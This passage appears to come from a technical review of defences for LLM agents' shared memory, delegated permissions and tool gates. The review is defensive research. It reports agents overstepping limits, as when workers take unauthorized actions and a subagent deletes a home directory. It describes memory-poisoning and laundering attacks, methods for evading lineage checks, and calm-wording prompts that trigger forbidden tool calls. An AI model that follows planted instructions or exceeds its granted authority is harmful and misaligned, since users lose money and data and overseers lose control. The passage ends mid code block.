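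Agents often failed on indirect questions. For example, a relative who wasn't entitled to medical details asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. The memory system A-MEM labelled its reply as redacted but still named the infection chart.

The failure rates overstate how much information leaked, because they also count replies of the wrong type. For instance, an agent that refuses to discuss a deleted fact fails the forgetting test if it doesn't classify its reply as "no memory". An agent can also pass the test even if the fact is still in the database, because *GATEMEM* tests only what the agent reveals.

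When the prompt contains the whole history, the model receives the protected facts and has to select which ones to reveal. A store that enforced the read rule of Rezazadeh and colleagues could withhold many of these facts from the model. The rule would still be hard to apply when a relative is allowed to see appointment times and one of the appointments is at a cancer clinic.

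## Tracking where a shared memory entry came from

Suppose agent A is researching lost parcels and reads a web page to which an attacker has added "Shops refund lost parcels up to $500 without proof". A saves a summary of its research in the shop's shared memory, including the line "Refunds for lost parcels need no proof up to $500", and the memory service signs it. A month later, agent B finds the entry and confirms that the signature is genuine. A had permission to write the entry and nobody has changed it since, but the rule came from the attacker.

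A has made the attacker's untrusted text look trusted. B can't detect this from the signature, just as it couldn't from Sharma's HMAC tags, so it needs the entry's lineage, a record of the earlier items the entry came from.

### How summaries lose their source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's memory presents outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or a confirmation. Six small open models wrote memories for cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with banking, travel, Slack and office tools while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The memories misrepresented outside content in this way in 96–100% of the attack cases.

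Qwen2.5-3B laundered the source in 99% of cases, but the attacker's action followed immediately in only 8%. The laundered entries stay in memory, where another agent may act on them later. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and their prompt didn't ask them to keep track of sources, so current models may well launder less. But asking a model to note the source in the memory's text isn't a reliable fix. In one set of 30 attacks with Qwen2.5-3B, 29 succeeded with such notes and 26 without.

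Software can also lose the source before a model sees the text. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, planted a forged user approval in material that coding agents read. In five tools that flatten the conversation into plain text, the approval appeared in the summary as the user's own words 87–100% of the time. This never happened in four tools that store each message's author in a separate field.

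### Passing distrust from a source to its summaries

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose keeping the source outside the text. Their system, MemLineage, stores with each entry a list of its parents, the entries the agent was reading when it wrote this one. Each link to a parent has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the new entry. The entry also has a trust level:

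- 0: trusted, such as something the user typed
- 1: derived from trusted entries
- 2: derived from untrusted entries
- 3: external, such as a web page

The writer signs the whole record with its key, including the links and the trust level, and the system adds a hash of the record to an append-only log. This stops an attacker who later edits the database from relabeling the web page as trusted.

A new entry c gets its level from its parents:

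trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Higher levels mean less trust, so the least trusted of the strongly linked parents decides the outcome. Suppose A's summary draws on the hostile page with weight 0.8 and on a note from Alice with weight 0.6, and τ is 0.3. Both links count, and the summary gets level 3. An attacker can't improve that by adding more trusted parents, as would be possible if the rule took an average.

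Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists through any number of summaries as long as every link on the path is stronger than τ. This holds because each entry is at least as untrusted as its strongly linked parent, so the first summary is at least as untrusted as the page, the second is at least as untrusted as the first, and so on.

The guarantee therefore depends on the weights. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything the agent had in front of it. This rarely misses an influence, but it marks too many entries as untrusted. After A reads one web page, even an unrelated note it writes is marked. Another method has a second language model judge how much each parent contributed. A third measures attention inside the model that wrote the entry, which requires access to that model's parameters. Ouyang and Hou haven't tested this third method.

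When B retrieves an entry, MemLineage verifies the signature, checks the log and shows the trust level alongside the text. B can still use A's note to answer a question. But if B tries to pay a refund based on the note, a check outside the model compares the payment's details with the labelled entries. The check can block the call, prompt the user, or replace an untrusted detail with one from a trusted source.

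A store that many agents use may need other kinds of links too. *MAP-Graph* (2026) also records which agents read or forwarded an entry, who verified or invalidated it, and which actions relied on it. If the shop discovers that a page was hostile, it could use these links to find the refunds that depended on the page.

### What the MemLineage tests measured

Ouyang and Hou compared three set-ups against three attacks:

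| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider without a registered key plants an entry | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| An attacker gets a false entry saved under the agent's key | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The agent saves a summary of hostile text | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Signatures stopped only the attacker who had no key. In the other two attacks, the agent's own key signed the false entry.

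This comparison used scripts instead of language models for both the attacker and the agent, so every result is 0% or 100%. The table confirms that the software follows its rules, but it can't show how often a real agent would fall for the attacks.

A smaller experiment did use live models. In one session an agent summarized an outside document, and in the next it saw only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the action the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini did in 2 of 10. With MemLineage neither model did, but there were so few trials that GPT-5.3-Codex's true rate could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never took the action, even without a defence.

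Ouyang and Hou also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on six banking cases from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in all six both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. To get this contrast, they made the agent easy to fool by telling it to treat workflow records in tool results as trusted instructions. AgentDojo's standard attack on an ordinary agent without a defence succeeded in only one of the six cases.

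The AgentDojo test also provides little evidence about lineage, because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts from one session to the next and so no chains of summaries to follow. The researchers' software used the benchmark's own answers to label which bill details the check should trust. The result shows that the check works when the labels are right, but not that MemLineage can produce the right labels.

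### When the warning disappears

A judging model may become less sure of each link as a text moves away from its source. Ouyang and Hou model this with weights that start at 0.9 and fall by a factor of 0.7 at each step:

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Summary | Weight of its link | Still untrusted if τ = 0.1? | If τ = 0.3? | If τ = 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
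| 3rd | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4th | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5th | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

A higher threshold makes the warning disappear sooner because fewer links count, even though it sounds stricter. An operator who tested only one summary would find that any threshold below 0.9 works, and might choose 0.5. The warning would then disappear at the third summary. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly a real judge's scores fall.

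When no link is above the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as fully trusted. At τ = 0.3, the fifth summary of a hostile page therefore has the same standing as something Alice typed. An attacker can aim for this outcome in several ways:

- **Leave out the parent.** If the software fails to record that A was reading the page, the summary has no untrusted parent.
- **Dilute its influence.** In one scripted test, surrounding the hostile text with trusted material cut its weight to 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the attack succeeded.
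- **Mislead the judge.** The judging model has to read the hostile text, which can contain instructions to score every link low. MemLineage passes the text to the judge as quoted data, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

An ordinary network fault could have the same effect. If the software can't reach the judge, it gives the link a low weight. Under Ouyang and Hou's rule, a link doesn't count if its weight is no higher than the threshold, so the entry may become trusted. They describe the low weight as the safe response, but in that case it is unsafe.

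Operators can instead refuse sensitive actions based on entries with no parents. In the scripted tests, this rule blocked one of four legitimate workflows. In that workflow, a user had saved a reminder to send an email, which had no parents because the user had written it from scratch. The system could exempt entries signed with the user's key, but then agents must never write under that key, and in the two-session test the agent's summary was saved under it.

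### Fixing authority at the origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an entry's authority shouldn't depend on anything an attacker can influence, including the links between entries. Louck's rival design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), fixes each entry's authority according to its origin. A monitor outside the model records the channel each item came through. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, an agent's own notes can only inform, and web pages and other outside content can't support an action at all.

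The design targets three kinds of laundering:

| How the attacker launders a value | What TMA-NM does |
| --- | --- |
| The agent summarizes hostile text | Gives the summary no more authority than its least trusted source |
| A trusted tool repeats hostile text | Gives the tool's result no more authority than its least trusted input |
| Several planted items agree with one another | Ignores untrusted items when counting confirmations |

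For example, if A takes an amount from a customer's email and runs it through the shop's currency converter, the result is still untrusted, even though the shop trusts the converter.

Outside information is sometimes correct, so the system needs a way to raise its authority. TMA-NM allows this if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user freshly approves the action. Two services don't count as independent if they come from one supplier or copy the same database. The user's approval works once, for one tool, value and amount. For example, if B is about to pay $120 that a customer requested by email, the order database and a separately run payment provider might both confirm the amount.

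Louck states three theorems about this kind of system:

1. A check that relies on an entry's content, or on links that depend on its content, can be defeated by laundering. The counterexample has three steps: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. If the system doesn't record origin when it saves an entry, an attack is possible.
3. If it fixes authority by origin and raises it only in the two permitted ways, no untrusted item can cause a consequential action without that confirmation or approval.

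Louck checked the theorems by having a program explore every state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. For the third theorem, the program examined 3,270 states. Louck also had the program verify that no single step can break the safety condition, then argued by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions.

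The third theorem shows little beyond the fact that a check blocks whatever it is set to block, because the condition the check enforces before an action is also the model's definition of safety. Labeling every origin correctly and finding sources that really are independent is harder. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero.

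### TMA-NM on eight models

Louck tested the design with eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two trusted sources | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, when unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
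| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM also stopped every attack in a separate set of 4,032 trials, but those trials matched values by comparing text, and an attacker might evade that check by disguising the value. The models tested are now about a year old or older. TMA-NM should still stop all of these attacks with newer models, because the decision is made outside the model, but newer models would probably resist more of the attacks without it.

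The lineage row doesn't show how often MemLineage itself would fail, because Louck tested an imitation of it and assumed that summarizing breaks the link to the source. In the simplest setting Ouyang and Hou describe, everything the agent was reading gets weight 1, so the link survives unless the software fails to record it. Repetition by a trusted tool is a more serious problem for lineage. Even when Louck made the imitation refuse every uncertain case, 74% of the attacks that used this repetition succeeded, because the value had come from a trusted tool.

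The two designs have more in common than the table suggests, because TMA-NM also needs a record of what A was reading to pass the page's untrusted status on to the summary. They differ mainly in how they treat A's note when that record is missing. MemLineage fully trusts the note by default, whereas TMA-NM lets an agent's note inform an action but not authorize it.

Louck puts memory shared across agents out of scope. TMA-NM assumes that one monitor observes every write and labels its origin. If agents A and B belong to different companies, B's monitor observes only an entry arriving from outside, and B's company has no reason to trust the label A's company gave it. Louck suggests a federation of authorities that vouch for origins, but hasn't built one.

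### Holding untrusted text behind a gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers sharing. It starts with a single user, whose approvals later count towards an entry's standing in the wider group.

In PerMIT, the main agent can't read untrusted memory. A second model with no tools searches it and returns a handle, a label such as h3 that stands for the text. If the main agent tries to put h3 into an email, a gate shows a person or a verifying model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. If the reviewer accepts, the system makes a trusted copy for use with the email tool and leaves the original untrusted.

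Jiang and colleagues prove two properties:

- **Action integrity.** Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves the same way in both.

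The second property means that hidden text can affect the agent only through what the gate displays. The proof assistant Lean 4 checked both properties for runs of any length, but only for the core of the single-user system. The proofs about sharing were written by hand and not checked by machine. None of these proofs shows that a reviewer will make the right decision.

An approval in PerMIT also covers more than a user might expect, because it applies to a value and a tool rather than a whole transaction. Suppose Alice approves a $120 refund on order 81 and later a $15 refund on order 82. The agent can then refund $120 on order 82 without asking, because she has already approved both $120 and order 82 as values for the refund tool. TMA-NM's single-use approvals are meant to prevent this substitution.

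Jiang and colleagues tested the single-user system on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction in the agent's memory. When the user later mentions a sensitive topic, perhaps after weeks or months of ordinary conversation, the agent sends the message to the attacker. With a common memory system and no defence, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against Kimi K2.5 but never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With PerMIT and a model reviewing each request, it never succeeded against any of the models tested.

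This is only weak evidence that the reviewing models judge requests well. When the gate accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the reviewers had few left to catch. Keeping the text away from the main agent seems to have provided most of the protection. Jiang and colleagues also haven't tested attackers who tailor their text to fool the reviewing model.

### Earning trust through endorsements

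Each approval in PerMIT is a signed, logged decision about exact content, so other users can count it as an endorsement. In the tested set-up, sharing works like this:

1. A user publishes an entry. Others can find it, but each must approve it personally before using it.
2. Each identity can endorse the entry once. After ten endorsements for a tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and new users can use it with that tool without approving it.
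3. If someone rejects the entry first, the system freezes its promotion and flags it. Up to 31 later users who need it then act as a panel.
4. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it.

The panel prevents one mistaken or malicious rejection from deleting useful knowledge, but it also gives false entries a second way in. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer spots a false entry. If an attacker controls two identities, one of which can sit on the panel, the chance of promotion in one attempt is at most

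(1 − q)⁸ + P(at least 19 of 30 honest panelists accept)

The attacker supplies two of the ten endorsements, so the first term is the chance that all eight honest reviewers miss the problem. For q = 0.6 it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel adds about 0.83%, for a total of 0.9%. Requiring more than ten endorsements would therefore make little difference, and better reviewers would help much more.

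But an attacker may get many attempts. If each of 100 attempts had a 0.9% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so a community also needs to limit how often people can submit entries. The promotion rate stayed below the calculated limit in five billion simulated attempts, but the simulation assumed the reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it. The risk would be higher if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

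Jiang and colleagues then had communities of 12 to 90 live agents build shared knowledge for telecom support tasks. They submitted 12 malicious entries, and the agents confirmed none. Twelve is a small sample, since an attack with a 20% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12 times. Each community also used a single family of models to write and review the entries, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

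### What the protection costs

The designs hold back different things, and each team measured the cost with its own tests:

| Design | What it holds back | Cost in its own tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MemLineage | Sensitive actions based on untrusted entries | Blocked 4 of 13 scripted actions that the user wanted |
| TMA-NM | Consequential actions based on untrusted values | Required user approval for every legitimate action with fewer than two trusted sources |
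| PerMIT, one user | All untrusted text, until someone approves it | Reviewing models rejected 3–34% of harmless requests |
| PerMIT, shared | Automatic use of entries without enough endorsements | Left out 2 to 25 of roughly 70 entries |

MemLineage blocks the least information because agents can read everything and it checks only sensitive actions. Its 13 scripted actions mixed trusted and untrusted material, and a cruder rule that blocks every sensitive action once untrusted text is present would have stopped all of them. In the AgentDojo test, the gullible agent finished the user's task in four of six cases when untrusted details were replaced with trusted ones, compared with two when the check refused the call.

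TMA-NM's 100% score for legitimate actions covers only actions with two trusted sources. When Louck removed the ability to raise an item's authority, task completion fell from 96% to 77%. It is unknown how often a shop would have two independent sources for a routine refund, and somebody would have to approve the payment whenever it didn't.

Xu and colleagues built a similar defence that treats an entry of unknown origin as untrusted. With 20% of the source information missing, it still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81%. False labels are more dangerous than missing ones. When 10% of user confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

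PerMIT's telecom test gives the most direct measure of useful knowledge lost. Jiang and colleagues gave new agents either every entry that a community of 90 had produced or only the confirmed ones, then scored how much of each task they completed:

| Model | No shared knowledge | All entries | Confirmed entries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 88% (71 entries) | 80% (48 entries) |
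| Kimi K2.5 | 79% | 90% (66 entries) | 89% (64 entries) |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 100% (70 entries) | 97% (45 entries) |

Sharing only confirmed knowledge helped, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the benefit was about a third smaller than from sharing everything. Part of that loss occurred because the agents worked one after another. An entry from the 85th agent, for example, had at most five later reviewers, so it couldn't collect ten endorsements. A community that kept running might eventually confirm such an entry.

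TMA-NM and PerMIT can both recover blocked information by asking a person, which takes that person's time and attention. In a simulation of 120 users, reusing endorsements saved each user an average of 2.4 approvals, or 38%. Neither Louck nor Jiang and colleagues measured how long people take to review a request, or how carefully they read after approving many harmless ones.

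## Handing over tasks and authority between agents

Suppose Alice tells A, "Refund order 81, up to $200, but only if the courier confirms that the parcel is lost." A hands the job to C, an agent that specializes in refunds, and C will ask B to pay. The handoff transfers three things, and a chain of signed permissions controls only one of them:

| What C receives | In the refund example | Does a permission chain control it? |
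| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Permission to request a refund on order 81 | Yes. C can't get more than A had |
| Task description | "Refund order 81, the parcel is lost" | No. A writes it in its own words |
| Context | The customer's emails and A's earlier work | No. The developer decides how much C sees |

Signing the description doesn't solve this. *AIP* requires each delegating agent to state the purpose of the handoff in a signed part of the token, but A can still leave out the courier's confirmation.

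### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

With OAuth Token Exchange, agent A has to contact the authorization server whenever it wants a narrower token for another agent. Macaroons and Biscuit let A make one by itself.

The issuer of a macaroon computes a tag from a secret key K, then uses each tag as the key for the next one:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "refund permission 7")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "order = 81")
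t2 = HMAC(t1, "amount <= $200")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "amount <= $120")
```

The issuer gives A the list of restrictions and the tag t2. A adds the $120 limit as the last restriction, computes the tag t3 and gives C the longer list with t3. C can't remove the $120 limit, because it would need t2 and nobody knows a practical way to compute t2 from t3. The refund service, which has K, recomputes all the tags and checks the request against every restriction. If C adds "amount <= $150" for another agent, the token remains valid but the $120 limit still applies.

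In an office example from *CAPMAS* (2026), an orchestrator agent restricts its token to project records before passing it to a manager agent, so the manager doesn't inherit access to personnel records.

As with any MAC, a service that can verify a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit avoids this with digital signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each block contains a fresh public key. The holder uses the matching private key to sign the next block, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain. *AIP* builds on Biscuit. Each handoff adds 340–380 bytes to the token, and verifying a chain of five handoffs takes less than a millisecond.

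Neither format requires A to narrow the authority it passes to C. If A is careless or misled, it could give its own $200 token to C, and the token would work for C unless the service also checks who is presenting it.

### AgentCap's rule for parents and children

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, name the authorized agent in every token, along with an action, a resource, a declared purpose, a session, an expiry time and a budget of calls. A token for C is valid only if it compares with A's token like this:

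- The action and the resource are the same.
- The call budget is no larger.
- The expiry time is no later.
- The number of further handoffs allowed is strictly smaller, so every chain must end.

C presents its token to a gateway in front of the tools. The gateway checks each signature back to the first token, confirms that nobody has revoked any token in the chain, and checks that the agent presenting the token is C. Checking a three-level chain takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

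The rule can't express Alice's limit, because the budget counts calls instead of dollars and nothing in the rule restricts the amount. The declared purpose doesn't help much either, because the model supplies it, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good intentions.

In scripted tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen authority or reuse it in another session. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero and on GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, but the models completed 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points fewer harmless tasks, respectively. AgentDojo tests single agents, so only the nine scripted attempts provide evidence about delegation.

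### A chain that starts with Alice

Proof-Carrying Messages calls a permission a grant. A grant can limit the fields of a request, including the amount. Ghosh's signer issues the first grant in a chain only after a person has approved its exact terms, and that person can't be the one whose agent is asking. The first grant lasts at most 24 hours. To pass on a grant, an agent asks the signer for a narrower one.

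Suppose Alice approves a grant at 10:00 and, unlike in the earlier example, allows A to pass it on:

| Grant | Largest refund | Order | Expires | Signer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice to A | $200 | 81 | 11:00 | Signs, because Alice approved these terms |
| A to C, at 10:05 | $120 | 81 | 10:15 | Signs |
| C to D, at 10:08 | $150 | 81 | 10:15 | Refuses, because $150 is more than $120 |

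D's $150 would have been within Alice's limit, but C can only pass on what it received. C can't use Alice's original grant instead, because that grant names A.

The signer compares the limits field by field, and a limit missing from the new grant counts as widening. If C offered D $100 but left out the order number, the signer would refuse that too. It also refuses to replace "exactly 81" with the equivalent "at least 81 and at most 81". Ghosh chose simple rules like this so that different programs always get the same result. Any request that satisfies the new grant also satisfies the one before it, so it satisfies Alice's terms however long the chain gets.

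B repeats these checks when it receives the request, in case the signer made a mistake. In Ghosh's benchmark, PCM accepted none of the 90 lies about authority. It also rejected 11 grants that Ghosh had signed with the real key to imitate a faulty signer.

### Two valid refunds that exceed the limit

Now suppose A passes on $120 to C and another $120 to D. Both chains are valid. C and D each request $120, and B pays $240 under a grant for $200.

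PCM's limits apply to each request separately, so even A alone could ask for $200 in each of two messages. The dollar budget in *AIP* is also a limit for each token. The software running the agents has to track the total, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*.

AgentCap's gateway checks how many calls a token has left, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe a counter shared by several children or a step that deducts a child's budget from its parent's. Under their published rule, an agent with permission for one refund call could give agents C and D one call each, and the gateway would allow both calls.

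One solution is a shared counter. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can get from a database, keeps one ledger for a task and all its descendants. For the refund, the ledger would start at $200. C's payment would leave $80, and D's request would fail. The service has to check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step, or C and D could both pass the check while the balance is still $200.

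The other solution is to divide the budget at the handoff. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, so A could give C $120 and D $80 but would have nothing left. C and D could then spend without consulting a central ledger each time. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so giving a child −$50 would have raised the parent's $200 to $250. *L3M* (2026) treats the child's budget as a loan and refuses one larger than the parent's remaining balance.

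Dividing the budget can still fail if a reply gets lost. Adapted to refunds, Zhu and Wang's example goes like this:

1. A divides Alice's $200 equally between C and D, and D spends its $100.
2. C requests a $100 payment, but the reply never arrives.
3. A assumes that C has crashed, takes back C's $100 and gives it to D.
4. D spends that $100, and then C's original payment goes through.

The total is $300. Zhu and Wang propose reserving the money before sending a request and keeping it reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment succeeded or never happened. Without such evidence, nobody can spend that $100 again, even if the payment failed. They prove that this keeps spending within the limit if, among other conditions, every payment goes through their gateway. Their tests simulated crashes, lost messages and late payments, but didn't involve a real payment provider.

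They also show that some loss of convenience is unavoidable. If a network split stops C and D from communicating, neither can tell whether the other has spent their shared money, so they must either divide it beforehand or wait until they reconnect.

### Taking a permission back

Suppose Alice changes her mind at 10:07. PCM has no revocation, so C's grant stays valid until 10:15. Ghosh caps the first grant at 24 hours because grants can't be revoked. AgentCap can revoke A's token, and this also stops C because the gateway checks every token in the chain. But the gateway needs up-to-date information about revocations, which a token can't carry.

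*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revoking an agent's permission with a problem in computer hardware. Processors keep local copies of data from shared memory, and when one processor changes the data, the other copies go stale. A token is similarly a copy of a permission, and revoking the permission makes the token stale. The harm depends on how many calls an agent can make before the revocation reaches it or the service it calls.

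Parakhin analyses four strategies and simulates them in three scenarios, measuring time in units called ticks. In the formulas, v is the number of calls an agent makes per tick:

| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | Sales agent | Bank agents | Agents that misbehave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify every agent (eager) | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Let the token expire (lease) | v × token lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
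| Check at intervals (lazy) | v × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Require renewal after n calls | n per token | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent makes 100 calls per tick, with a token lifetime of 60 ticks or a limit of 50 calls. The bank scenario has ten slower agents and three levels of delegation. In the last scenario, the system revokes permissions automatically after agents start making unusually many calls.

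The call limit has an advantage because a faster agent can't do more with a stale token than a slower one, but the size of that advantage in the simulations depends mostly on the settings. The sales agent's 120-fold improvement over expiry is just 6,000 divided by 50. In the last scenario, tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation lasted only 300, so they never expired. With the slower bank agents, expiry did slightly better than the call limit.

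Parakhin reports that the sales agent's results match the formulas exactly. For the lazy strategy, they match only if the network delay is one tick. The scenario's delay is five ticks, for which the formula gives 2,800, so the result of 2,400 is within the bound but doesn't match it.

The call limit also applies to each token separately. Ten child tokens with 50 calls each allow 500 calls, and a hijacked agent could use them for the most damaging actions available. Someone other than the agent also has to count the calls. Renewing a token after every 50 calls adds little overhead because only 2% of calls need a check, but for refunds it makes sense to check before every payment. Even if a token is revoked quickly, the agent still has the information it has already read.

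### What to remember about old grants

When Alice revokes A's permission, the system has to work out whether C keeps its own. C loses its permission if it came only from A, but keeps it if Alice also granted it directly. A list of who currently has permission isn't enough to work this out, because before the revocation the list is the same in both cases.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that there can be a huge number of these hidden differences. Suppose Alice gives a permission to the first of N agents, and each agent passes it to the next. Agents may also have extra grants from Alice or from others further up the line. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants. None of them changes who has permission now, but each can affect who keeps it after a revocation. Because each extra grant may or may not have been made, even three agents have eight possible histories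 that look the same today.

To track one permission across 100 agents, a system needs about 100 bits without revocation and can need about 10,000 with it. A database can easily store 10,000 bits, which is only 1.25 kilobytes. Letting each agent receive the permission from only one source would reduce the storage needed, but an agent could then have no backup when its source loses the permission.

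The difficulty comes when language models keep this record in their own notes. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of histories with opposite correct answers, counting a pair only if the model got both right. Four open-weight models got at most 2 of 16 pairs right when given an extract of at most 256 tokens from the event history. They got 15 or 16 right when a trusted service also supplied the current decision. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from the extracts, because the extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical.

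Two of the open-weight models also kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record of the grants. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. It is safer for agents to check a record kept by the permission service than to rely on their own notes.

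### When the task changes along the way

None of these checks would detect the omission if A told C to refund order 81 without mentioning the courier, because C's grant would still be valid and a $120 request would be within every limit.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a user's restrictions survive handoffs when nobody is attacking the system. It used 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In one task, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of vendor payments, but to issue nothing without approval. The agents have tools for both preparing and issuing the payments. On average, a task comes with about 11 tools and reserves three actions for the user's approval.

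The benchmark doesn't use signed tokens. In the runs without a defence, an agent can call a reserved tool, much as it could with a valid token that covers too much. Averaged over five models, these were some of the results:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight agents working as equals | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
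| Two levels of supervisors, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Having more agents doesn't explain the difference, because eight agents of equal rank rarely overstepped their authority. The deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool use, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

Xu and colleagues blame unauthorized actions mainly on lead agents that drop or weaken the user's restriction when they restate the task. More than 70% of the losses they found occurred at the first handoff. But lost restrictions can't explain most of the unauthorized actions. With three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorized actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the model judging the transcripts found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. The judging model caught 83% of such losses in a comparison with human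 labels, so its mistakes probably don't explain the gap. Many workers seem to have received the restriction and violated it anyway.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. With supervisors, it often lost the restriction but took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 9.4% when the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did everything, but rose to 24.9% when Sol led a team of Nano workers, which a company testing only Sol would have missed.

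A narrow permission can limit the damage even when the task description is wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the filesystem. An enforced permission covering only the project directory would have blocked the deletion, however the subagent interpreted its task.

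Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. In both, a separate model reads the user's original request and sets a policy that marks each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval or forbidden. The first defence checks every call against that original policy. The second passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent can narrow but never widen it.

| | Check against the original request | Pass a narrowing policy along |
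| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized actions | Fewer with every set of models | None |
| Necessary calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Largest change in tasks completed | 4.5 points | 36.3 points lost |

The second defence was safe but often impractical, because agents didn't know what later agents would need and so narrowed the policy too far. In the refund example, A might give C a limit of $100 when the refund is $120. The first defence avoids this, but it relies on a model to interpret the user's request. The researchers had the system automatically approve every confirmation request, so the main results don't show how many mistakes a person would have caught.

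The shop could combine the two approaches, using the chain to enforce Alice's $200 limit and a separate checker to compare each payment with her original request. That request makes the refund depend on the courier's confirmation, which the checker would still need to get from somewhere other than A.

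## Checking authorization at the tool instead of in the model

So far, B has checked signatures, limits and expiry times before paying a refund. But the language model that makes B's decisions can't verify a signature by reading it, so ordinary software has to do that. If the software then gives the model a note reading "Verified: Alice approved this refund", the note is only text, and an attacker can put the same words in an email.

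In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested how models respond to claims of authority, using agents with a tool that deletes files. GPT-5.5 never called the tool when the request used alarming terms such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" and "OVERRIDE". It did so in 84% of trials when a calm note described the deletion as routine maintenance and claimed no authority. Nobody had authorized the deletion in either case, so the model's refusals seem to have depended on the wording.

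Telling the model to insist on a signed token doesn't solve the problem, because the model can ignore that instruction too. In another of Leong's tests, a forged record in the context led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 to attempt a forbidden call in at least 99% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A separate program in front of the tool rejected every attempt because none came with a valid token.

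In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into unauthorized actions. They persuaded the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, enforced by a program outside the model, a similar group failed in all 879 attempts.

### Inside a tool gate

A program of this kind is a tool gate: it sits outside the model and checks authorization before a tool carries out an action. MemLineage's check on sensitive actions is one example. For refunds, the core of a gate could look like this:

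```
def may_run(call, proof, policy, used, now):
    rule = policy.get(call.tool)
    if rule is None:
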